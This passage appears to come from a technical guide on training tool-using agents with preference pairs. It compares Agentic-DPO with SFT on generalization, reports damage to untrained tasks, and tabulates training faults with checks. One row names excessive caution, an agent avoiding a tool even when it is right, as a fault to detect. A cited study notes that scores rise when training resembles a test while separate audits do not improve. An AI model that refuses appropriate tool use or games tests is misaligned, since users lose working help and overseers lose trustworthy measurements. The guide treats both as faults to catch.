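The damage can also appear in tasks that no pair covers. Yuan tested the trained model on three tasks. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0% in extracting details from filings, from 98.8% to 95.2% in tool calls, and from 93.8% to 63.6% in sorting requests into five categories. In sorting, the model sometimes invented categories, such as `TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2`. The training data contained no pairs for sorting or extraction, so missing coverage alone doesn't explain why sorting fell so much further. Yuan suggests that sorting suffered because its one-label answers looked least like the long prose in most of the pairs, but with only three tasks, this is a guess.

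### How far a correction carries

After training on the pair for order 1182, the agent should also handle another customer's address change. Ideally, it would also move a hotel booking when asked, without cancelling it first. Agent studies test this kind of generalization, but they differ in what they change between training and testing.

Mind2Web tests how well agents use websites, including on tasks, sites and subject areas absent from its training data. Chen and Yuille report that, averaged across these three categories, their 9-billion-parameter agent chose the right step 64.4% of the time after Agentic-DPO, compared with 45.6% after SFT and 52.4% after SFT with varied formats. The agent evidently learned something from preference pairs that applied to unfamiliar websites.

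The gain was much smaller when they changed the whole collection of tools. They trained a model of the same size on one public dataset and tested it on another, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The table shows accuracy on the leaderboard's standard questions and on questions from real users.

| Model | Standard questions | Questions from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.7% | 56.1% |
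| SFT | 81.9% | 51.5% |
| Agentic-DPO | 84.2% | 57.2% |

SFT made the model worse on real users' questions. Agentic-DPO avoided that loss but scored only 1 to 1.5 points higher than the untrained model. Corrections probably help most with similar tools and do little for very different ones.

Chen and Yuille also altered tasks in seven ways that had no counterpart in training. Accuracy was 86.9%, nearly as high as the 89.6% for two kinds of change that training had included. The comparison with SFT is less reliable here because SFT with varied formats scored about 61% in this test, with very large differences between runs, but 81% on altered tasks in the paper's main results.

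Good results on cases that closely resemble the training data can be misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), which is not a DPO study, found that training directly on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

None of these tests covers the states that follow an agent's own serious mistakes. Learning what to do after a wrong cancellation requires separate pairs whose prompts include the cancellation and its result.

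### What to measure

Hugging Face's software logs the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected actions as `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`, and their average log-probabilities as `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected`. It can compute the same figures on pairs kept out of training. Developers can spot some of the faults from these figures, but others appear only when the agent acts.

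| Fault | Sign in the training log | Test on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | `rewards/chosen` below zero while `rewards/margins` rises | Sample actions in each pair's state and count those that are neither chosen nor rejected |
| The rejected action is still more probable | `logps/chosen` below `logps/rejected`, for responses of similar length | Count how often the agent repeats the mistake |
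| Length bias | None that is reliable | Compare the length of the agent's messages before and after training |
| Wrong labels | Some pairs keep a large negative margin | Have a second reviewer check those pairs |
| Excessive caution | None | Include requests for which the rejected tool is the right one |
| Damage to other tasks | None | Repeat the tests that the agent passed before training |
| Narrow learning | Margins much smaller on held-out pairs than on training pairs | Use new customers, renamed tools and different kinds of request |

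The log contains averages, so `rewards/chosen` can be positive even when the chosen actions in a group of pairs lost probability. Long chat messages can outweigh short tool calls in the average. Computing the figures separately for each tool helps reveal this, but finding mislabelled pairs requires the margin for each pair.

Large margins on held-out pairs are weak evidence that the agent still does its task well. In Yuan's runs, the average margin was 6.98 on held-out pairs and 7.12 on training pairs, so the preferences had carried over almost perfectly. Yet the same models' accuracy at sorting requests had fallen by 30 points. Stopping early wouldn't have fully prevented this, since accuracy had already fallen by 12 points when the margin was about 1.

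The tests also have to grade actions by their effects. Midway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6% because the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan counted both as correct, accuracy was 98.8%. A shop that compared tool calls character by character would likewise mark "14 Elm St" as a failure, even though the parcel would reach the same address.
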